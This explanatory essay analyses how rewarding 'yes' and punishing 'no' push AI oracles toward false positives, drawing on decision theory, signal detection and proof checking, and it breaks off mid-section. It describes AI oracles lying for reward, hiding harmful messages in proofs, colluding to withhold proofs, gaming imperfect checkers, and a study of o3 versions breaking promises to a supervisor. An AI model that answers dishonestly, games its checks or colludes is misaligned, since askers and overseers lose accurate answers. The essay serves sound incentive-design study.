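# Rewarding "yes" and punishing "no": how payment schemes push question-answering AI systems toward false positives

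## What it means to reward yes and punish no

An oracle is an AI system whose only task is to answer questions. A person asks it a question, reads the answer and decides what to do. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) lists oracle AI among the designs researchers have proposed for keeping very capable systems safe, and describes an oracle as a system that makes forecasts about the world but does not pursue goals autonomously.

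Something must still lead the oracle to give one answer rather than another. Often it is a payment, i.e. a score that the system acts to increase or that its developers use to train it. The asker is whoever asks the question, sets the payments and uses the answer. Many askers are looking for something, such as a fault in a program or a drug that binds to a certain protein, and are disappointed by a no. Rewarding yes and punishing no then looks like ordinary payment for results. A 2010 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, raised the worry that every answer would be yes under a scheme that rewarded a checked yes and punished a no.

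### Belief, honesty and the two kinds of error

A yes/no question has one true answer, but the oracle is usually unsure which it is. Its belief, p, is the probability it gives to yes being true. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this dispute in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and use "belief" in a common-sense way, to mean the probabilities that follow from the system's internal model of the world. The arithmetic below requires only this sense of the word.

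Friedl and colleagues also distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it reports whatever the answerer considers most probable. For a yes/no question, the honest answer is yes when p is above one half and no when p is below it. They give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report a player offside and the referee repeats their call, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes they have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct report. He is also honest but not truthful, this time because he is mistaken about his linesmen.

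A false positive, or false yes, is a yes when the truth is no, and a false negative, or false no, is a no when the truth is yes. Honest oracles make both errors out of ignorance or poor judgement. Payments can also lead an oracle to give the wrong answer when it believes the right one.

### Payment that depends on the answer alone

In the simplest scheme, the system gains R for answering yes and loses P for answering no, where R and P are both positive, and nobody checks the answer against the facts. The system's answer and the correct answer can each be yes or no, which gives four possible combinations.

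| | Truth is yes | Truth is no |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle answers yes | +R (correct) | +R (false positive) |
| Oracle answers no | −P (false negative) | −P (correct) |

Each row holds the same payment twice. An oracle with belief p therefore expects the following:

- from yes: p × R + (1 − p) × R = R
- from no: p × (−P) + (1 − p) × (−P) = −P

The belief p cancels out, so saying yes earns the oracle R + P (the payment gap, G) more than saying no at every value of p from 0 to 1. Suppose that R and P are both 1 and the asker wants to know whether 1,001 is prime. An oracle that has already factored it (7 × 11 × 13) has a belief of 0 that it is prime, yet it gains 1 by saying yes and loses 1 by saying no.

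The oracle's choice depends only on the sum of the reward for yes and the punishment for no. If the asker drops either one, the oracle still does better to say yes. Smaller payments weaken this incentive but don't reverse it. A more capable oracle doesn't help either, because the scheme rewards yes whether or not it is true. If investigating a question takes any effort, the oracle does better to say yes without investigating.

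Suppose the asker puts 1,000 questions to the oracle, and the true answer to 100 of them is yes. The oracle says yes to all 1,000, so it gets those 100 right and produces 900 false positives. It produces no false negatives, so an asker who counts only missed cases will see a perfect record. But the answers give the asker no information, because the chance that a question's true answer is yes is 10% both before and after the oracle says yes.

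By comparison, an honest but fallible oracle gives useful answers, though neither a yes nor a no is certain. Suppose it says yes to 90 of the 100 true cases and, by mistake, to 45 of the 900 false ones. Of its 135 yeses, 90 are right, so a yes raises the chance that a case is true from 10% to about 67%. Its 865 noes include 10 errors, so a no lowers that chance to just over 1%.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because it depends on the mix of questions. If the true answer to 900 of the 1,000 questions had been yes, the oracle that always says yes would have been right 90% of the time, but its answers would have been just as uninformative.

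Economists know this result from the study of cheap talk, in which an informed sender passes a costless message to a receiver who then acts on it. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, restates the classic argument. If the sender strictly prefers some actions to others whatever the facts are, and two messages would lead to different actions, the sender will always send the one that leads to the action he prefers, so the message cannot reveal anything. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), the sender wants the receiver to choose as high a number as possible, while the receiver wants to choose the number closest to the truth. If the game is played only once, then in every equilibrium the sender's message never varies and the receiver picks the average he expected beforehand. This outcome is called babbling, which *Randomization and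 Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) describes as an equilibrium where no information passes and the receiver acts on his prior beliefs.

Cheap talk is an inexact match for the oracle's situation, because a sender in cheap talk cares about what the receiver does, while the oracle is rewarded for the answer itself. The oracle's case is simpler, since it doesn't need to predict how the asker will react.

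Barton's analysis also covers the case where the payment gap G is zero, which gives the oracle no reason to lie or to be honest. A sender whose preferences ignore the facts cares only about how often each outcome occurs, not when. If the oracle is such a sender and says yes to exactly 100 of the 1,000 questions, it collects 100R − 900P whether those are the 100 true cases or 100 chosen at random. Payment by the answer alone can therefore influence how many yeses the asker hears, but it cannot reward the oracle for saying yes to the right questions.

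A real system could have some aversion to saying what it does not believe. Let L be the most payment it would give up to avoid a dishonest answer. When its honest answer is no, it says no only if L is greater than G, the gap between the payments for yes and no. If the two answers pay the same, even a slight aversion is enough to keep it honest, but an aversion smaller than the gap has no effect. An asker who relies on this aversion should at least keep the stakes low, so that G stays small.

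All of this happens because the scheme's payment does not depend on whether the answer is true. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) considers a question-answering system that receives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, so p no longer cancels out.

### Three meanings of "no"

So far a no has meant that the claim is false, but in practice it can also mean that a search found nothing or that the answerer does not know. Friedl and colleagues point out that a question to an unsure answerer has several readings, including "is there an answer that you believe?" and "what is your best guess?", and they adopt the best guess. Under that reading, an oracle with a belief of 0.3 honestly answers no. If the asker instead wants to know whether the oracle believes the claim, no is equally honest at 0.3 and at 0.5, where the oracle has no view either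 way.

An oracle that gains R for yes and loses P for no will say yes in all these situations. The asker's loss varies between situations, and so does the share of false answers, which averages 1 − p if the oracle's beliefs are well founded.

**When the claim is false**, punishing no pushes the oracle to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The question about 1,001 is an example. The oracle knows that the number isn't prime, and a no would let the asker cross it off a list of primes. Almost every yes that the punishment produces is false, because p is close to zero.

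When an oracle searches a program for a security flaw and finds none, its "no" means only that it found no proof of a flaw. How strongly that suggests the program is safe depends on how good the search was. Suppose half of all such programs contain a flaw and the search finds 80% of existing flaws. Out of 100 programs, the search finds nothing in 60, of which 10 have a flaw it missed. The chance of a flaw after an empty search is therefore about 17%, and a forced "yes" is false five times in six. If the search finds only 20% of flaws, it finds nothing in 90 programs, of which 40 are flawed. The chance of a flaw is then 44%, and a forced "yes" is false about 56% of the time.

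Punishing an empty search can also penalise the oracle for something outside its control, because there may have been nothing to find. This might be tolerable if it led to longer and better searches, which it could if a yes counted only when the oracle produced the flaw. But if a bare yes is enough, the oracle can say yes without searching.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, covers it with a cup, and asks the oracle whether it shows heads. The oracle assigns heads a probability of 0.5. If it can only answer yes or no, a no may mean that it cannot tell, and punishing that no pushes it to guess yes. Half of these guesses will be correct, so there are fewer false positives than in the prime number example. But the asker loses the warning that the oracle is unsure. A guessed yes looks the same as a calculated one, so an asker who would have looked under the cup after hearing "I don't know"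 may not look.

Depending on which of the three meanings "no" has, the asker should drop the claim, search again by another method, or gather evidence. An asker who punishes every "no" the same way, without first defining the word, discourages all three reports.

### Reasoning about payments and learning from them

The calculation with R and P describes an oracle that knows its payments, compares them and picks the larger. Present-day language models get their habits from training, and a model can learn to say yes without making that comparison. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the model tries answers, a grader (usually an automated process) scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

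If a model earns R for answering yes and loses P for answering no, the gap between the two payments is G = R + P. When the model answers yes to a question with probability y, its average payment is yR − (1 − y)P = yG − P, which rises with y. Training changes y indirectly, by adjusting internal numbers on which y depends. In the simplest case there is a single number, θ, with y = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Training then moves θ along the slope of the average payment, G × y × (1 − y), which is positive for every y between 0 and 1. This slope does not depend on whether the answer is true, so training pushes the model towards yes on true and false claims alike.

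Learning is also slower when a model rarely says yes. The slope is 0.25G at y = 0.5 but about 0.01G at y = 0.01, some 25 times smaller. A model at the lower value gets few chances to learn that yes is rewarded, and may keep saying no for a long while. An oracle that reasons about its payments would switch to yes as soon as it learned of them.

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) proposes calling reward in this setting a "cognition-updater". In his example, a person presses a button whenever an agent puts trash in a trash can. The agent is probably attending to the trash, and the press strengthens whatever rules of thumb led it to put the trash in the can, even if it never thought about the button. For a model that was rewarded for saying yes, the strengthened rule might be "say yes", "agree with the person asking", or "look for points in favour". These rules give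 the same answers in training but could well give different answers to other questions.

Friedl and colleagues make a related distinction between designing payments and designing training. An auction designer takes bidders' preferences as given and sets rules that make telling the truth immediately benefit them. A developer training a model shapes the preferences themselves and hopes they will persist when there is no reward, such as when a member of the public questions the finished system. By the same reasoning, a model that learned to say yes because it was rewarded can keep doing so after the rewards stop.

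The habit and the calculation look much alike from the outside while the rewards stay fixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers further trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, one describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and the other a grader that rewards honesty. The two copies should behave much the same if the model acts from habit, but differently if it acts on its beliefs about the grader, which the paper calls reward-seeking.

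Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to get the work done. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time. Because the test concerned promises in coding work and the models were not finished products, these figures don't measure how often a model would give a false yes for the sake of reward. They do show that a model's beliefs about what is rewarded can strongly affect its behavior, and that this effect grew over the training run. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies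 with the setting. For example, a model might follow habits of pleasing the user in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

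## How the payments set the belief at which an oracle says yes

Now suppose the asker always learns the truth before paying. The payment can then depend on both the answer and the facts. The oracle's belief matters because a yes may bring a large reward if it is right but a large penalty if it is wrong. An asker who learns the truth only some of the time must also allow for false answers that nobody catches.

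### Four payments and one threshold

There is one payment for each combination of answer and truth. A negative number is a penalty.

| | Truth is yes | Truth is no |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle answers yes | Y₁ | Y₀ |
| Oracle answers no | N₁ | N₀ |

An oracle with belief p expects the following:

- from yes: p × Y₁ + (1 − p) × Y₀
- from no: p × N₁ + (1 − p) × N₀

Yes therefore pays better than no when

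p × (Y₁ − N₁) > (1 − p) × (N₀ − Y₀).

Let B stand for Y₁ − N₁, which is what a correct yes gains over a false no. Let A stand for N₀ − Y₀, which is what a correct no gains over a false yes. If A and B are both positive, the oracle does best to say yes when

p > A / (A + B).

The oracle should say yes only if its probability for yes is above A/(A+B), where A is what it has at stake if the truth is no and B is what it has at stake if the truth is yes. When A and B are equal, this threshold is one half. When A is three times B, the threshold is 75%.

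Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the same rule for machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as "fraud" and "not fraud". His "reasonableness" conditions require a wrong label always to cost more than the right one, so A and B must both be positive. If A is zero or negative while B is positive, the best policy is to label every case positive. The unchecked scheme breaks the conditions in this way because B is R + P but A is −(R + P).

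### A bonus for saying yes

Take a scheme that pays 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. A and B are both 2, so the threshold is 1/2 and the oracle does best to answer honestly. Now add a bonus b for any yes, right or wrong. A correct yes pays 1 + b and a false yes pays −1 + b. A falls to 2 − b and B rises to 2 + b, so the threshold becomes

(2 − b) / 4 = 1/2 − b/4.

A bonus of 1 lowers the threshold to 1/4. A bonus of 2 lowers it to 0, so the oracle never earns less by saying yes than by saying no. With that bonus, an oracle that is certain the truth is no earns 1 either way, and any larger bonus makes it say yes too. Deducting b from every no has the same effect on the threshold as adding b to every yes, so b has the same role here as the payment gap G in the unchecked scheme.

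The effect of a bonus for saying yes depends on how sure the oracle is. An oracle that is certain 1,001 is not prime earns 1 for no and, with a bonus of 1.9, only 0.9 for yes, so it still says no. With a bonus of 2.1, yes earns 1.1, so the oracle wrongly says yes. A bonus below 2 therefore has no effect on questions the oracle can settle. On doubtful questions, even a small bonus matters. A bonus of 0.1 lowers the threshold for saying yes from 0.5 to 0.475, and the oracle switches from no to yes wherever its belief lies between the two.

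The effect of the bonus depends on its size relative to the payment for accuracy. If a correct answer earns 10 and an incorrect one costs 10, a bonus of 1 lowers the threshold only from 0.5 to 0.475. An asker who cannot remove a bias toward yes can therefore reduce it by increasing the payment for accuracy.

A payment that depends only on the truth doesn't change the threshold. Suppose the asker pays the oracle an extra 5 whenever a drug turns out to bind to its target, whatever the oracle answered. Y₁ and N₁ both rise by 5, so B stays the same. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, state the general property that adding a constant to one column of the table changes no decision. This requires that the oracle be unable to influence the truth. If it could make the drug bind, the extra 5 would give it a reason to do so.

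One of Elkan's examples illustrates the point, although he uses it for another purpose. The cost table for a German credit dataset assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. Elkan objects that refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant was, so both refusals should have the same cost. The table misstates the bank's total gains and losses, but correcting it only subtracts 1 from both costs for good customers, so the bank should still lend when the chance of repayment exceeds 5/6.

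### When a low threshold does no harm

With a threshold of 1/4, an oracle whose belief is 0.3 says yes, although by the ordinary standard its honest answer is no. This misleads an asker who assumes the ordinary standard, but an asker who knows the payments can work out that yes means the oracle's belief is above 1/4 and no means it is below. Both answers are then accurate reports of what the oracle believes.

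Suppose an oracle has well-founded beliefs about 1,000 questions. Its belief that the answer is yes is 0.9 on 200 of them, 0.3 on 300 and 0.02 on the other 500, so about 280 of the true answers are yes. The expected results are as follows.

| Threshold | Yeses | Correct yeses | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 200 | 180 | 20 | 100 |
| 1/4 | 500 | 270 | 230 | 10 |
| 0 (always yes) | 1,000 | 280 | 720 | 0 |

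Lowering the threshold from 1/2 to 1/4 adds 210 false positives and removes 90 false negatives. If a false negative is twice as bad for the asker as a false positive, she should prefer the higher threshold. If it is three times as bad, she should prefer the lower one. The simplest way to get the answers she needs is to set A and B in proportion to how bad each error is for her. The oracle then says yes exactly when she would act as if the answer were yes, given the same belief.

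Screening tests often call for a very low threshold. Landy points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that for an airport baggage screener, a false alarm means a closer search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss can mean a bomb on the plane. Ling and Sheng make the same argument about cancer, where a missed case delays treatment and may lead to the patient's death. If a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, the threshold is 1/100. A yes at a belief of 0.02 is wrong 98% of the time, but it is still the right choice if it only sends the patient for a better test.

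The best threshold can also vary from one question to the next. Elkan describes a bank that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount when it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $20 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 34%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%.

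No calculation can determine how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. In a report on aviation security, Scurich (2022) calls the acceptable trade-off an inherently subjective value judgment.

A bonus for yes can make answers more informative. Suppose an oracle assesses thousands of chemical compounds and gives none of them more than a 0.2 probability of working. If the asker pays only for accuracy, the oracle honestly says no to every compound, and she learns nothing about which to test first. A bonus of 1.6 lowers the threshold for yes to 0.1, so the oracle says yes to only the more promising compounds. Ling and Sheng describe the same problem with rewarding only accuracy in classifiers, where most methods that aim for accuracy will probably label everything negative if only 1% of cases are positive.

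Low thresholds do harm when someone reads "yes" as "probably true". In the example with 1,000 questions, an asker who makes this mistake at a threshold of 1/4 will trust 300 extra yeses, of which 210 are false. Even an asker who understands the payments may pass the answers on to people who don't. A patient who gets a "yes" from a cancer screen with a threshold of 1/100 needs to know that it can mean a chance of cancer as low as 1 in 100.

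The other danger is that every belief clears the threshold. An oracle guessing at coins under cups has a belief of 0.5 in heads each time, so at a threshold of 1/4 it calls heads on every coin. The same payments would cause few wrong answers if the oracle could see the coins. An asker therefore cannot judge a threshold without some idea of how the oracle's beliefs are spread. That spread depends on the quality of the oracle's evidence and on the base rate, which is the share of questions whose true answer is yes. Many philosophers hold that social and moral values bear on how much evidence a scientist should demand before accepting a claim. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) similarly argue that nobody can set that standard without information about base rates.

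### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well an observer can tell yes cases from no cases and how readily the observer says yes. Researchers developed it for radar in the Second World War, according to Scurich, and it has since spread to psychology, medicine and engineering. Landy's example is a person on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps and must decide whether someone is there.

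In the standard model, the observer combines all the evidence into one number, x. The values of x follow a bell curve when the true answer is no, and another of the same width, centred on a higher value, when it is yes. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the discriminability, d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The observer chooses a cut-off, c, and says yes whenever x is above it.

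Landy derives the best cut-off for an ideal observer, a line of work he traces to Green and Swets's book of 1966. The observer should ask how many times more probable x is if the truth is yes than if it is no. This number is the likelihood ratio, and yes pays better when it exceeds

β = (P(no) / P(yes)) × (A / B),

where P(yes) is the base rate and P(no) is 1 − P(yes). This is the threshold rule again, written in odds. The observer's odds for yes, p/(1 − p), are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and yes pays better when these odds exceed A/B. Measured from the peak of the "no" curve, the best cut-off is

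c = d′/2 + (ln β) / d′.

Rare targets raise c, and harmful misses lower it. Baggage screeners face both pressures, because bombs are very rare and missing one is a disaster. The formula for c requires bell curves of equal width, but the rule about odds holds for evidence with any distribution.

The formula gives the results below for an observer with a d′ of 2 who is paid 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The hit rate is the share of true cases that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false cases that get a yes.

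| Base rate | Bonus for yes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of yeses that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 50% | 1 | 94% | 33% | 74% |
| 10% | 0 | 46% | 2% | 74% |
| 10% | 1 | 67% | 6% | 55% |

A bonus of 2 sends both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to 100% at either base rate. The observer gets no better at telling yes from no in any of these cases, so the bonus raises the hit rate only by raising the false-alarm rate too.

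An asker who has a set of questions with known answers can use this to find out why an oracle has started to say yes more often. Landy gives the example of an observer who says yes on 47 of 60 trials with a signal (78%) and 21 of 60 without one (35%). These rates imply a d′ of about 1.17 and a cut-off of about 0.39. The observer leans slightly toward yes, because a neutral cut-off would be half of d′, or about 0.58. A rise in d′ under a new payment scheme means the oracle has become better at telling when the answer is yes, whereas a fall in the cut-off with no change in d′ means it has only become readier to say yes.

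### What people do when the payments change

People respond to payments as the theory predicts. Kloosterman, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, showed 16 people a rapid stream of line patterns and asked them to press a button whenever a square appeared. In some nine-minute blocks the researchers deducted money for missed squares, and in others for false alarms. Calculated from the median counts, the hit rate was about 87% and the false-alarm rate about 15% when misses cost money, compared with about 70% and 2% when false alarms did. Participants' ability to detect the squares (d′) changed much less, at 2.0 when misses cost money and 2.3 when false alarms did.

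The payments may not explain the whole effect, because the instructions also changed. Participants were told either to detect as many squares as possible or to press only when really certain. *Threat of Shock and Aversive Inhibition* reports a similar pattern in a task where people either act or hold back. Participants scored 71% hits and 47% false alarms when the payoffs favored acting, compared with 57% and 36% when the payoffs favored holding back.

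Kloosterman and colleagues also found evidence that payments may do more than move the cut-off. They compared two models in which evidence builds up over time until it reaches a bound for "square" or "no square". In one model the penalties give the observer a head start toward an answer, and in the other they add a constant push toward it. The constant-push model fitted better for 15 of the 16 people, though by eye both fitted reasonably well. If that model is right, the payments affected how people took in the evidence as well as how much of it they required. The threshold calculation leaves this possibility out because it assumes that the payments don't affect the belief.

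People also tend to shift their cut-off less than they should, which researchers call conservatism. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked 319 people which of two squares held more dots. On some trials a correct answer earned 3 points for one side and 1 for the other, so participants should have chosen the low-paying side only when they were at least 75% sure of it. Participants adjusted much less fully to the payments than to information about which answer was likely to be right. When the researchers announced a higher reward for the left side before showing the dots, the median cut-off moved 0.19 from neutral, compared with an ideal shift of 0.69. When they instead said that the left side was three times as likely to be right, it moved 0.58, compared with an ideal shift of 0.76.

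Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, tested a case in which every belief clears the threshold. Students studied computer-generated figures and later judged whether each test figure was old or new. The figures looked so alike that the students could barely tell old from new. A correct answer earned 10 cents, and in some blocks a miss cost 20 cents while a false alarm cost nothing. A is 10 and B is 30, which gives a threshold of 1/4, the same as a bonus of 1 in the earlier example. Half the test figures were old, so the best policy was to say "old" every time. Without feedback, students still said "new" to 28–29% of the old figures. In blocks where false alarms cost 20 cents, the best policy was to say "new" every time, but they said "old" to 32–33% of the new figures. Feedback after each answer reduced these errors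 to roughly 20%.

Kantner and colleagues think that people rely too much on evidence even when they can see how poor it is. Green and Swets had suggested that observers dislike giving the same answer on every trial and feel it would be irresponsible to ignore what they saw or heard. Kantner and colleagues doubt that boredom explains much, since few students would knowingly give up money for variety. In another experiment, which simulated a security patrol, they told participants that an equipment fault had prevented them from studying any suspects. Even with nothing to remember, participants made only modestly fewer of the errors they had orders to avoid.

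This reluctance gives an asker some protection against badly chosen payments when the answerer is a person. An oracle that maximizes its payments would offer no such protection and would call every figure old.

### Training a classifier to a threshold

Elkan mainly studies how to build a classifier that applies a given threshold, since standard methods aim for accuracy and so use a threshold of 1/2. Developers often do this by changing the mix of training examples. To get the decisions that suit a threshold of 1/4 from a method that uses 1/2, the developer keeps only a third of the negative examples. Ling and Sheng explain that base rates and costs are interchangeable, so doubling the share of positive examples has the same effect as doubling the cost of a false negative. An oracle may therefore say yes too readily because it was trained on too many yes cases, even if its payments were balanced.

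Elkan argues that changing the mix of training examples has little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree methods that were standard at the time. He recommends training on the data as they are, estimating a probability for each case, and then applying the threshold. This keeps the system's beliefs separate from the user's gains and losses, so the same estimate can serve both cautious and bold users. The method depends on accurate probabilities, though Ling and Sheng note that a correct ranking of cases is enough if the developer can find the best cut-off by testing on known examples. An asker could follow the same advice by asking for p itself, but she would then need a payment scheme that rewards the oracle for stating p accurately.

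## Paying only for a yes that comes with a proof

An asker who cannot find out the truth herself may still be able to check a proof of it. She can use a checker, which is a person or procedure that accepts or rejects an answer or its proof, and count a yes only if the checker accepts the oracle's evidence. If the checker never makes a mistake, she can safely reward yes and punish no.

### Why a perfect checker rules out a false yes

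Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the essay behind the LessWrong discussion mentioned earlier, proposed this arrangement for an oracle that is hostile to its users. The oracle never speaks to the asker. It sends a proof to a filter, which tells the asker only whether a valid proof arrived. The oracle gains R if the filter reports yes and loses P if it reports no. There are three cases:

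- **The claim is false.** No valid proof exists, so the filter reports no whatever the oracle sends.
- **The claim is true, but the oracle has not found a proof.** The filter again reports no.
- **The claim is true and the oracle has a proof.** The oracle gains R by sending the proof and loses P by withholding it.

The oracle has a real choice only in the third case, where it loses the whole payment gap, G, if it withholds the proof. This gap led the oracle to say yes to everything in the unchecked scheme, but here it only gives the oracle a reason to hand over the proofs it has.

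For example, the asker might want to know whether 1,001 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The oracle earns its reward by sending 7 and 143, which the checker multiplies. If the question is about 1,009, which is prime, no pair will pass, so the oracle cannot get a yes.

The payment gap also affects how hard the oracle searches. A search is worthwhile for the oracle if its chance of success multiplied by G is greater than its cost. If R and P are both 1 and a search costs 0.5, the oracle will search when its chance of success is above 25%. Raising P to 4 lowers that figure to 10%, so punishing no can be useful here.

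This assumes that the oracle cares more about G than about anything it could gain by withholding a proof. Christiano worried that a hostile oracle might choose, from many valid proofs, one containing a harmful message. He suggested asking a series of fresh oracles whether they could find a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on, then working out the proof digit by digit in the same way. Commenters objected that the oracles might coordinate, each accepting its punishment so that the asker ended up with a proof that suited them all. Christiano later added a note saying that the scheme does not work. Coordinating oracles could withhold valid proofs, but they still could not get a false yes past a perfect checker.

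### What a no means

Under this scheme, "no" means that the checker received no valid proof. How much this counts against the claim depends on how good the search for a proof was, just as it would for a search that found no security flaws.

If the asker's probability for the claim was h beforehand and the oracle finds a proof of a true claim with probability s, her probability after a no is

h(1 − s) / (1 − hs).

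When s is 0, this equals h, so she learns nothing from a no. If a mathematical conjecture was 90% likely to be true, a no lowers that to about 86% when s is 30%, and to about 8% when s is 99%.

A capable oracle can have a low s if the asker allows too little time or too short a proof. An oracle that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, in a single character will fail whether or not the hypothesis is true. An asker can estimate s by including some claims she already has proofs for, provided they are about as hard to prove as the others.

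### Why a no can be harder to prove

Satisfiability is a standard example of a problem where yes is easy to prove. The question is whether a logical formula can be made true by choosing "true" or "false" for each of its variables. Take this formula:

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

The formula is true if a and c are true and b is false. Finding such a combination may take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the brackets.

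Showing that no combination works is a different task. This formula can never be true:

(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

With two variables there are only four combinations, and each makes one bracket false. But 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations, which is too many to list.

NP is the class of yes/no questions where every yes has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and co-NP is the matching class for no. "Short" means that the proof's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Satisfiability is in NP. It is also in co-NP if every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, but nobody knows whether this is true, and most researchers doubt it. Some unsatisfiable formulas do have such a proof. If a formula with 1,000 brackets contains the four above, for example, pointing them out is enough.

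An oracle paid for proofs can therefore always prove a correct yes about satisfiability once it has found a solution, but it may have no practical way to prove a correct no. One commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that the oracle could therefore deceive the asker, who cannot tell a failed search from a withheld solution.

The same imbalance occurs outside mathematics. Aaronson's *The NP genie* lists questions whose answers people could check, such as where to find the remains of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 or intact dinosaur DNA. A search party can confirm a correct location, but there is no comparably simple way to confirm that no intact dinosaur DNA exists.

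The asker can partly correct the imbalance by paying R for a valid proof of either the claim or its negation, and deducting P only if she gets neither. The payments then give the oracle no reason to prefer yes to no, and an empty result means the question is unsettled. But one proof may still be harder to find than the other. One input that crashes a program proves that it has a flaw, while proving that no input will crash it may take far more work. Some mathematical statements can't be proved or disproved in a given system of axioms.

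Another option is an interactive proof, in which the checker asks the oracle a series of partly random questions. The oracle can convince the checker that a formula is unsatisfiable, with only a tiny chance that the checker accepts a false claim, but it may need enormous computing power to do so.

### Repeated tries against an imperfect checker

Few checkers are perfect. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) treat programs that check formal mathematical proofs as free of false positives. But these programs only check that a proof establishes its formal statement. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that Lean, a widely used proof checker, cannot confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. They cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that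 reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

Suppose the checker accepts a bad proof with probability e. An oracle with no valid proof loses P if it sends nothing. If it sends a bad proof, it gains R with probability e and otherwise loses P. Sending the bad proof is worth e × (R + P) more on average, which is positive for any e above zero. Punishing "no" makes this worse, because a rejected proof adds no further penalty.

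The oracle may also be able to try again. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n bad proofs gets through is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 1%, this is about 10% for 10 tries and 63% for 100. To keep it below 5% over 100 tries, the checker's error rate would have to be about 1 in 2,000.

The base rate also affects how many accepted answers are false. The table assumes that e is 1%, that the oracle can prove every true claim, and that it tries up to n times to prove each false one.

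| Tries per false claim | Chance of accepting a false claim | False share of accepted answers (half of claims true) | False share of accepted answers (10% of claims true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 46% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 85% |

If the oracle cannot prove every true claim, the false shares are even higher. An asker who sees only the accepted proof, and not the 99 rejected before it, may therefore trust it far too much.

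In practice, a checker's errors are often not independent. A checker might accept any proof for 1% of claims and make no errors on the rest. Extra tries then leave the chance of accepting a false claim at 1%. If the checker instead accepts any proof containing a certain phrase, an oracle that discovers the phrase can get every false claim accepted.

The asker can limit the number of tries or add a second checker. If two checkers each accept 1% of bad proofs and their errors are independent, a bad proof passes both about once in 10,000 tries, and at least one of 100 tries succeeds about 1% of the time. But checkers of the same kind tend to share weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models acting as judges gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

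### Resampling until something passes

Resampling, which means generating answers until one passes a check, runs into this problem even without any attempt to deceive. Stroebl and colleagues studied it in programming, where the check is usually a small set of tests. They had models write programs for two benchmarks, at least 200 attempts per task on one and 50 on the other, then ran the programs that passed the original tests through much more extensive hidden tests.

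Weaker models produced more false positives, which limit what resampling can achieve. If only 80% of a model's passing programs are correct, more tries won't raise that share. Even with unlimited tries, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. These models are now old, but the limit applies to any model whose wrong answers sometimes pass.

The researchers also scored each result, giving 1 for a correct program, 0 if nothing passed, and a penalty for a program that passed but was wrong. Even when computing time was free, the best number of tries was often below 10. Tasks that needed many tries tended to be harder, so a program that finally passed was more likely to be wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best number of tries for a weak model could be zero.

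Stroebl and colleagues considered false rejections less serious, since the model can simply try again until the checker accepts a correct answer.

### Training with checkers that make mistakes

Developers now train many models with a similar reward scheme, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A checker compares the model's answer with a reference answer or runs tests on it, and the model gets a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. A common version has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. An answer that fails while others pass becomes less likely, so a reward of 0 works like a punishment.

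Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when such a checker makes random errors. Let e again be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and r the chance that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer earns 1 − r on average and a wrong answer earns e, so being correct is worth

J = 1 − e − r.

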